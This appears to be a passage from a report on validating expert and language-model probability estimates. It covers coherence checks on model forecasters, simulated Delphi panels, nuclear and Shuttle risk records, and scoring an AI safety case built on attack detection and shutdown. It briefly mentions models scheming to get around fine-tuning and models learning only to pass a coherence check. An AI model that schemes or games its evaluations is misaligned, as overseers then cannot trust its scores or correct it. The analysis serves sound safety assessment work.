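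The sure loss proves that at least one of the engineer's numbers is wrong, but not which one. She could remove the inconsistency by lowering the 30% to 20%, raising the 40% to 60%, or raising the 50% to 75%. Coherent numbers can also be absurd. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, yet nobody can build a Dutch book against her.

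### Consistency and accuracy across language models

Most of the recent work applies these checks to language models, which can answer thousands of related questions in separate conversations, whereas a human expert remembers her earlier answers and can make later ones consistent with them. In 2023 Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo broke even the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to one, on one-sentence forecasting questions.

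Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then asked whether consistency predicts accuracy. They tested eight models on ten consistency rules, using questions that had resolved, but too recently for the models to have seen the answers in training. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, and compared it with each forecaster's Brier score. A high correlation in the table means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

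| Predictor of the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the conditioning rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the conjunction rule | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Violations of the negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations of all ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The 0.92 is the strongest of many correlations from a small set of forecasters, so it is probably partly due to luck. The more important result is in the last row. By this measure, the ten rules together predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did, so much of the link may be that better models do better at everything. With a second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

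The negation rule may predict so poorly because a forecaster who knows nothing can always pass it by answering 50% to every question. Those same answers fail the conditioning rule, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers so that a bettor could gain less from inconsistencies between them. This made its forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

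Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link in newer models. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. Their measure is again the guaranteed profit, which here equals the least by which someone would have to move the worst-fitting probability to make the whole set coherent. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have met the outcomes in training, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

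Coherence also depended on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. Some of these remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold. Its incoherence almost disappeared when the prompt contained all 14 questions at once. Putting related questions side by side therefore makes the test much easier, probably for human experts too.

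The same check works on questions with no answer yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, and its probabilities needed adjustments of 0.7 to 0.8 points. These adjustments show that its long-range forecasts contained errors, but they don't show how accurate the forecasts were.

Developers can also train models to be coherent. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several successful attempts, including one in which training on forecast outcomes also reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules. Coherence that is a by-product of learning from outcomes is a reasonable sign of skill, but if a developer rewards coherence itself, a high score may only mean that the model has learned to pass the check.

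### Which answers to distrust

A correlation across models helps an organiser choose a model, but an organiser who already has an estimator needs to know which of its answers are unreliable. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) examined this problem in seven current models. In one type of question, a model reads reports about a claim and the track records of the sources behind them, and must judge whether a source is careful. If the model thinks the source is 70% likely to be careful, and gives the claim a probability of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if not, it should give the claim an overall probability of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. Potash asked for the component probabilities and the overall probability in separate conversations, and knew the correct probability for every item.

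The models almost always passed simple checks such as negation. They were less consistent when they had to reason through a hidden cause, although answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 differed from those implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. Within every model, more inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations between inconsistency and error of 0.40 to 0.62. Highly inconsistent answers had two to five times the error of answers with almost no inconsistency.

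If two ways of estimating the same probability give answers 20 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 10 points or more, but the check doesn't show which one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were usually the less accurate ones when the two disagreed, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had smaller errors on average.

Small inconsistencies are much less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, had an average error equivalent to about eight percentage points for probabilities near 50%, about four times its average inconsistency. Some of this error was unavoidable because many items described the evidence only in words such as "usually", though most experts also receive evidence in this form.

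### Response to evidence

The rules of probability also determine how much an expert should change her mind when she sees new evidence. The dam inspector in the peer-prediction example thought warning signs were three times as common at cracked dams as at sound ones, so seeing them should triple her odds that a dam is cracked, raising her probability from 50% to 75%. If she moves only to 55%, she contradicts her own figures. She also contradicts herself if she plans to become more confident in a claim whether a test succeeds or fails, because she should then already be more confident.

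Usually nobody knows exactly how strong the evidence is, so an organiser can check only whether the estimate moves in the right direction. Even this test can be hard to pass. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models broke the conjunction rule in 0–10% of items but failed a dose-response test about 30% of the time. That test checks whether a probability keeps moving in one direction as a relevant factor increases.

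Another check is to withhold evidence. If an expert's estimates are just as accurate without the file she was supposed to read, she probably didn't use it. Measuring accuracy requires a known answer, so this test needs a measurable proxy, which is a quantity similar to the target that someone has already measured. Calibration questions for human experts are such proxies.

### Scalable Delphi and the held-out scores

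*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used both ideas to test panels of language models as a cheap replacement for human experts. Each panel has five copies of the same model, each instructed to play a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. The full procedure follows the Delphi method, and another copy of the model writes the anonymous summary.

The proxies were scores on the cybersecurity benchmarks BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which measure how often AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding or repairing a flaw in software. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores with a description of each agent, and asked it to predict the hidden score. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the correlations between predicted and actual scores were between 0.87 and 0.95. A revised version, with 73 scores to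 predict instead of 58, gives correlations of 0.91 to 0.98.

They then repeated the exercise with the names and descriptions removed. In the first version, the correlation on Cybench fell from above 0.85 to about zero or below. On CyberGym it fell from above 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.7. On BountyBench it fell only from above 0.92 to about 0.82, because the missing scores could still be estimated from the remaining numbers. Agents there detect at most 12.5% of the flaws but repair as many as 90%, so knowing which column a missing score belongs to is enough for a fair guess. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79.

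The panels' estimates might have come from memorised published results instead of the descriptions. To check, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench scores without giving them any other information. The models' typical errors were 19 and 13 percentage points, compared with about five when they had the evidence. This is good evidence that the panels' estimates drew on the material provided.

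However, the benchmark test did not examine the Delphi procedure, because each prediction was the average of five separate answers, without a second round. The scores were also unusually easy to estimate, since a panel could reason that one agent was weaker than a second and stronger than a third. A panel estimating the chance that a real attacker succeeds against a hospital has no similar comparisons to use.

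### Why a correlation of 0.95 is not calibration

Like the AUC, a correlation can be perfect when every prediction is wrong. If four agents score 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a panel predicts 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is at least 30 points too high.

The revised version of *Scalable Delphi* therefore adds better measures. It treats each benchmark task as a separate yes-or-no event, and GPT-5.1's panel had a Brier score of 0.129 on these events. Murphy's decomposition splits this score into 0.006 for miscalibration, minus 0.040 for discrimination, plus 0.163 for base-rate uncertainty. The miscalibration is small, but 95% of the tasks come from CyberGym, where the gap between predicted and actual scores was still larger than chance would explain.

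The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz do not count an estimator as reliable unless its ranges contain the truth about as often as intended. The panels' ranges contained it only 39–80% of the time. The lower figure is far below any usual standard, so by that criterion an organiser should not use those ranges, even if she uses the central estimates.

### Comparisons with human panels

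Lorenz and Fritz also asked the model panels questions without known answers and compared their estimates with those of human experts. In a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues, two panels of cybersecurity specialists had estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while those of GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 points.

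If the GPT-5.1 panel is within 5.0 points of one human panel, it must be at least 11.6 points from the other, and nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth. Opus 4.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 12.8 points.

On other questions, the two models disagreed widely. The model panels and the human experts estimated how many attackers there would be, from a baseline of ten, if AI could solve the hardest benchmark task. The median estimate was 27 for GPT-5.1's panel, 30 for the human experts and 175 for Opus 4.1's panel. At least one of the model panels must be badly wrong, although both had the same evidence and had predicted benchmark scores well.

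A question about ransom payments shows how ambiguous wording can mislead a whole panel. The question was meant to ask for the size of a payment. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. In each model's panel, four of the five members multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. With clearer wording, every member of both panels started near $550,000. The only member of the Opus 4.1 panel to read the ambiguous version correctly first answered $575,000. In the second round, after seeing the others' answers, it cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier. An organiser who saw only the final numbers would have taken the narrower spread for progress.

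In a replication of a study on melting ice sheets, Lorenz and Fritz updated the briefing with measurements made after the original study. These showed almost no rise in sea level beyond the earlier trend, and GPT-5.1's median forecasts fell by about 20%. For 2300 under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lowering the forecasts was sensible, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right. A few years of data might justify only a much smaller change to a forecast for 2300.

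### Fifty simulated experts and a safety case

Barrett and colleagues had already used a simulated panel to estimate the probabilities of "defeaters", doubts that would undermine part of an AI safety case if they proved justified. The panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, which rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge.

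To validate the method, Barrett and colleagues ran it on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters on Metaculus, and Barrett and colleagues report that the panel was better calibrated on this set. They point out that the humans had an advantage, because the comparison used the last human forecasts before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's information ended.

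The test showed that the procedure runs and that a small model's moderate answers can match observed frequencies reasonably well on general news questions. It did not show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones, so better calibration than Metaculus does not mean a better Brier score. A hundred questions are also few for a calibration check, and Barrett and colleagues call the result preliminary.

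Extrapolating from Metaculus questions to defeaters is also a large step. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, each figure varied by only four to seven points. They count this stability in the method's favour, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

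Several of the defeaters are too vague to be clearly true or false. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" received 69%, but it is almost certainly true that they may. The right probability could be very different for the claim that at least one serious attack will stay undisclosed for a year. The narrow band of answers might mean that the seven doubts are about equally likely, or that the model assigns about 70% to any plausible worry. An organiser could easily test this by adding some plausible doubts that she knows to be unfounded.

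GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and has long been superseded, so its performance is weak evidence of what a panel of current models would do. Anyone who swaps in a newer model has to repeat the validation.

### AI forecasters and people in late 2026

The newer models are much better forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026, and 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

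Four individual professionals still ranked above every bot on the summer leaderboard. The near-tie also applies only to the best bots; a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Identifying the best bots requires resolved questions, which an organiser with slow or unanswerable questions lacks.

Other comparisons also suggest that the gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the Metaculus comparison, in which people and bots forecast the same new questions. De Neufville (2026) reported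 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These results make language models reasonable candidates for an expert panel. However, the results come from questions that resolve within months, and accuracy on such questions may not carry over to long-range ones, for language models or for human forecasters.

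### Passing every test with the wrong starting point

An estimator can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong. For example, two panels might estimate the chance that a new AI system will enable a serious cyberattack. Before seeing any test results, the first panel says 1% and the second says 10%. Both then learn of a result that they consider five times as likely if the system will enable an attack as if it won't. The first should move to 4.8% and the second to 36%.

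Both panels obey every rule of probability and update by exactly the right amount given what they believe about the evidence. They could also predict benchmark scores equally well, because those predictions don't depend on how often capable systems lead to real attacks. Both panels would therefore pass consistency checks, evidence tests and benchmark proxies, even though one panel's probability is more than seven times the other's.

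Failing these tests can disqualify an estimator, but passing them doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. If betting at a panel's probabilities could lead to a guaranteed loss, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, and if the panel's estimates ignore decisive evidence, nobody should rely on them. To choose between the 4.8% and the 36%, an organiser needs evidence about how often such attacks happen.

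## How past risk estimates for reactors and spacecraft compare with the record

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long had to estimate the chance of disasters that had rarely or never happened, often to show that a machine was safe enough to use. Enough time has passed to compare some of their estimates with the accidents that followed.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a disaster into steps whose probabilities are easier to estimate. The analyst lists the events that could start an accident, works out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The total risk is the sum over all the paths. For reactors, the usual total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) that seriously damage the fuel.

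Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, there is a 25% chance that the staff won't restore power before the core overheats. This path contributes

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.000005,

or one core-damage accident in 200,000 reactor-years.

The failure rates of generators and pumps can come from maintenance records, but experts have to estimate what the records lack, such as how well a building would withstand an accident. They may also have to judge how often one cause disables several safety systems. If one in ten generator failures has a cause that stops both machines, such as a flood, the risk in the example rises almost sixfold, to one in 34,000. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at Japan's Fukushima plant. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*,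 calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 together would be about one in 100 billion.

The individual inputs to reactor risk estimates have a fairly good record. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that the component failure rates used generally agreed with operating experience. Where early assessments relied on experts' estimates of how often accidents would begin, those estimates turned out to be too high. But accurate inputs can still produce a total that is too low if the analyst leaves out a path to an accident. The first full probabilistic risk assessment for reactors, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, gave only cursory attention to fire, although a serious fire struck the Browns Ferry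 plant in Alabama that year. Analysts later added detailed fire models, and a French study led them to add accidents during shutdown.

### Core damage per reactor-year

The Reactor Safety Study put the risk of a core meltdown at one per 20,000 reactor-years. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect 0.75 meltdowns. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

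If accidents are independent and the expected number is m, the probability of exactly n accidents is

e⁻ᵐ mⁿ / n!

With m = 0.75, three or more accidents would occur about 4% of the time, which is moderately strong evidence that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the most pessimistic of the usual PRA figures for their type of reactor. At that rate, three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would occur 19% of the time, so that many would not be very surprising.

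The gap is wider for large releases of radioactive material. Sornette and colleagues calculate that the highest typical estimate, one in 100,000, implied about 0.1 releases, but there had been two, or four if each damaged Fukushima reactor counts separately. They call the discrepancies worrying but warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

### Which accidents and which reactors to count

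The observed rate depends heavily on who is counting:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactor ever connected to the grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The three famous accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
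| US reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |

The highest rate is eight times the lowest. The rows with 11 accidents and with Fukushima-type containments come from Thomas Cochran, a critic of the industry, whose figures Siu and colleagues reproduce. Raju's count of eight leaves out experimental reactors but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany.

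Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and all three count towards the share of reactors lost. But they should count as one event in the formula above, which assumes independence, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The same problem arises when one jump in the oil price spoils ten inflation forecasts.

Siu and colleagues object to using any of these rates for a particular plant, because dividing accidents by reactor-years ignores differences in design, site and age. Operators' estimates for 61 American reactors ranged from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor-year and averaged one in 20,000. At that average, there is about a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 American reactor-years, so Three Mile Island alone doesn't contradict the average. From the American record, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% interval from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,250.

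The world's fleet mixes old and new reactors. According to the IAEA's *Age Distribution*, about half of the 417 reactors operating in July 2026 were at least 40 years old, while 52 had run for less than ten years. But if old accidents cannot be used to test estimates for improved plants, those estimates have hardly been tested. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the global record and the models should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

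Raju directs the same record at the makers of new reactors. Westinghouse estimated one core-damage accident in about two million reactor-years for its AP1000. If every possible accident rate is equally likely in advance, the chance that the true rate is at or below a claimed rate λ, after n accidents in T reactor-years, is approximately

(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

when λT is small. With six accidents, this gives Westinghouse's figure a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Raju then lets safety improve as the industry gains experience, and the probability is still only about one in a trillion.

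The record shows that older reactors were nowhere near as safe as Westinghouse says the AP1000 is. It is much weaker evidence about the AP1000 itself, because Raju's model assumes that safety has improved by a factor of 50 at most. Even with the full fiftyfold improvement and six accidents, the present rate would be about one in 32,000, some 60 times Westinghouse's figure. The model therefore almost rules out Westinghouse's claim that its new design is hundreds of times safer than the historical average before any evidence about the design is considered. The claim may well be wrong, but Raju's near-certainty that it is wrong comes largely from the assumed limit on improvement.

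### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and Columbia was lost on its return in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

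If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate, it would have been 39%. Two losses are enough to reject the managers' estimate, but they are consistent with a wide range of others. Assuming the risk was the same on every flight, the 95% interval for that risk runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

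The managers had a relevant base rate and dismissed it. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials argued that the rockets Ullian counted carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The nuclear regulator similarly objected to global accident rates because past failures came from different machines. The regulator's case is stronger because it can point to specific changes in design and operation.

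Near misses were also evidence of risk. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a depth of a third of their radius. Officials concluded that the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood how they behaved.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment, informed by 30 years of experience, to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. A news story reprinted by collectSPACE gives the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. A version reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. By these figures, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was also far too optimistic about the Shuttle of their time. That estimate compares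 well with the full record partly because NASA made the vehicle safer after each disaster.

The reassessment is also a model, though, and the early record can't confirm it. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is 0.0080 if the risk per flight is 1 in 10 and 0.0079 if it is 1 in 100, so the first 25 flights fit the two estimates about equally well. Both probabilities are about 800 times what the managers' figure implies.

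Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more debris struck the Shuttle. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%, so no single probability was correct for all 135 flights.

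### What a clean record can rule out

If a machine fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in N uses is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A clean record therefore gives good evidence only against failure rates higher than that. The 24 safe flights before Challenger could rule out a risk above about 1 in 8, but not a risk of 1 in 10.

The Shuttle's main engines provide a longer test, since neither loss began with them. Feynman collected four opinions about the risk they posed:

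| Source | Estimated risk per flight | Chance of no loss in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent consultant | 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 | 26% to 7% |

The clean record favours the lower estimates but is too weak to reject even 1 in 50 at the usual 5% threshold. It is also almost no help in choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The table is rough because an engine could fail without destroying the Shuttle and because NASA kept modifying the engines.

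Reactor estimates are even harder to check. The world's reactors have accumulated around 20,000 reactor-years of operation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, including nearly 5,000 since the end of 2012 without another meltdown. If the old rate of one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years still applied, there would be an almost 40% chance of seeing none over that period. To support Westinghouse's figure at the usual 95% level, AP1000s would need about six million reactor-years without core damage, which would take a fleet of 417 reactors 14,000 years.

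### A margin for unknown dangers

Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how much risk an assessment misses, so that engineers could add a margin for it. They took NASA's retrospective model and removed what the agency had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. For the period just before the Challenger flight, the full model's risk estimate was about five times the reduced model's. Even a detailed probabilistic risk assessment at the time would therefore have put the risk at only 1 in 50, rather than about 1 in 10.

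One comparison with the record suggests that the total risk from reactors was four to ten times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The higher multiple is based on two meltdowns in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a period that ends soon after Chernobyl, which makes the early rate look high. The count also includes Chernobyl itself, a Soviet reactor of a very different design from the American plants the study covered.

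Rockets have a much larger record, with 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. The two risks were about equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Across the vehicles they examined, the risk typically halved after about 40 flights. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) explains that probabilistic risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have exposed many of its faults.

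This margin recalibrates an estimate using the records of earlier machines instead of an expert's earlier forecasts. The record supports raising estimates for unfamiliar designs, but the factors range too widely, from one to ten, to determine by how much. An engineer must still judge whether a new machine is more like Delta or Soyuz, and there is no record of how accurate such judgements are.

### When expert judgements of safety risk are valid

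*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews research on whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents. It distinguishes expert status from accurate forecasting. NASA's managers had expert status, but their estimate of accident risk was about a thousand times lower than the engineers'.

Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts have an advantage where they understand the physical causes, as in calculating the load on a structure or the spread of a fire, but they find no good evidence of one for rare accidents. Their main source is a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright of studies comparing experts with lay people. The best-known study, by Slovic and colleagues, included a geographer and a lawyer among its risk experts. Rowe and Wright examined eight others and found recurring faults in the choice of experts and tasks. None of the eight showed whose estimates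 were more accurate. In a separate experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates only slightly better than lay people did, even though they worked with such data. People who estimate rare accidents also get almost none of the feedback that builds expertise.

This evidence is too weak to show that experts are no better than anyone else. Even so, the highlights published with Rae and Alexander's article include the unqualified claim that expert estimates of risk "do not have superior accuracy". The claim in the abstract is more qualified and gives special standing to experts on well-understood local causes.

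Using several experts has the best support. If three experts say 2%, 4% and 9%, their average is 5%. When the truth is 6%, their errors average three points, but the error of their average is only one. When the truth is 10%, all three are too low, and the error of their average is five points, the same as the average of their errors. Rae and Alexander rely here on Larrick and Soll's work on averaging and on a 1989 review by Clemen, in which combining forecasts always improved them. But if every analyst has missed the same danger, all their estimates will probably be too low.

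The evidence for letting experts talk to one another is mixed. Discussion can expose mistakes in reasoning, but a group may also follow its most confident member.

Some evidence supports formal elicitation. Rae and Alexander cite Morgan's finding that asking for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate reduces the influence of the first number that comes to mind. Practice questions with feedback can also reduce overconfidence. However, researchers have mostly tested these techniques on questions with known answers, not on forecasts. Rae and Alexander regard the value of weighting experts by their performance on test questions as unsettled. They also find mixed evidence for splitting a problem into smaller estimates, the method central to PRA. Smaller questions let specialists contribute what they know, and some errors cancel out, but the problem may be broken down incorrectly.

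They find no evidence that complicated ways of combining judgements, such as fuzzy logic or neural networks, beat a simple average. One review they cite found more than 30 papers that used networks of conditional probabilities to combine expert opinions on shipping accidents, and none showed that the method improved accuracy.

Some safety standards set failure targets so low that no realistic amount of testing could confirm them. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who gives a probability for such a system is in practice endorsing its design and the process that produced it. They would prefer experts to describe the dangers, the safeguards and the quality of the evidence. They acknowledge that treating expert judgements mainly as communication conflicts with regulations that require a system to meet a numerical risk target.

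## Scoring the claims in an AI safety case

Powerful AI systems have no long accident record, and no industry standard sets how much testing they need, as standards do for car electronics and aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in a safety case for such a system, using part of the hypothetical case about cyberattacks. The result depends on the probabilities experts assign to the claims at the bottom of the case, and nobody has checked whether experts can judge such claims accurately enough.

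### Seven probabilities and their product

The part they examined supports the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. Three leaf claims divide up the week:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

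Each leaf claim comes with a side-claim about its evidence, for example that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. A seventh component states that the three activities follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave all seven illustrative probabilities:

| Part of the argument | Leaf claim, given its evidence | Side-claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
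| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Withdrawal within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between the activities | – | 80% | 80% |

If the seven components are independent, the probability that all of them are true is their product, which is only 17%. The other method adds up the doubts:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)].

The doubts here add up to 150%, so the lower bound is below zero and uninformative. The sum is exact only if no two components can fail together, although Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact for independent doubts. The lower bound holds however the components are related.

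If the fragment's seven components are equally probable, each needs a probability of about 99.3% for the whole fragment to reach 95%. This holds under either method, since 0.993⁷ and 1 − 7 × 0.007 are both about 0.95. A complete case is much larger, and industrial safety cases can have around 500 elements. If 500 independent components all had to be true, each would need a probability of 99.99% for the case to reach 95%.

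The product estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold, not how likely the system is to be safe, so a low product does not mean that disaster is likely. If detection takes two days and revision takes two, the first leaf claim is false, but the developer can still meet the seven-day limit. A slow response also does no harm unless someone mounts an attack.

It also penalises thoroughness, because each uncertain claim an author adds lowers the total. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 framework supplies both formulas, let analysts raise the result by hand to compensate. That may be reasonable, but the final number then depends on another judgement.

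Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals mainly to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree. The product suits this purpose because raising one component by a given factor raises the total by the same factor, whatever the other components are. For example, new attacks made without AI have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on the detection claim. If answering that doubt raised the claim's probability from 60% to 85%, the total would rise from 17% to 25%. Resolving doubts about whether staff would follow the shutdown protocol might raise the probability of the withdrawal claim from 80% to 90%, and the total to 20%. So the developer could sensibly start with monitoring, even if the 17% itself means little.

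### Shared causes and alternative arguments

The components are unlikely to be independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may serve monitoring, revision and withdrawal. Suppose three claims each have a probability of 90%. The chance that all three are true is 73% if they are independent, 90% if they are either all true or all false, and 70% if no two can fail together. Multiplying the probabilities therefore gives too pessimistic a result if a good team does everything well, but could give too optimistic a result if the budget is fixed and money for monitoring comes out of the money for shutdown.

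A developer can also support one claim in several ways. For example, it might look for new attacks both in criminal chat groups and in the threat reports that companies' security teams share. If each source has an independent 80% chance of revealing an attack in time, the chance that at least one does is 96%. But if there is a 10% chance that the attackers leave no trace in either, the combined chance falls to 89%, even though each source still has an 80% chance on its own. Backup generators at a reactor have the same weakness if one flood can stop them all.

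A developer can also put the uncertainty into the claim itself, for instance by claiming that losses above a stated sum have a probability of at most 1%. This is easier to support than a claim of no unacceptable risk, but harder to score, because if such a loss occurs, the developer can reply that 1% events sometimes happen.

### Why safety engineers distrust the numbers

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some of the critics doubted that anyone could turn a complicated body of evidence into a reliable probability for a leaf claim. Others expected two analysts to give very different numbers, with no way to tell whom to trust. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse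 than no number", because people outside the field might believe it.

Eleven of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had not used them on a real system. Only two of the 19 interviewees had done so. One liked the methods and the other gave no clear opinion. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

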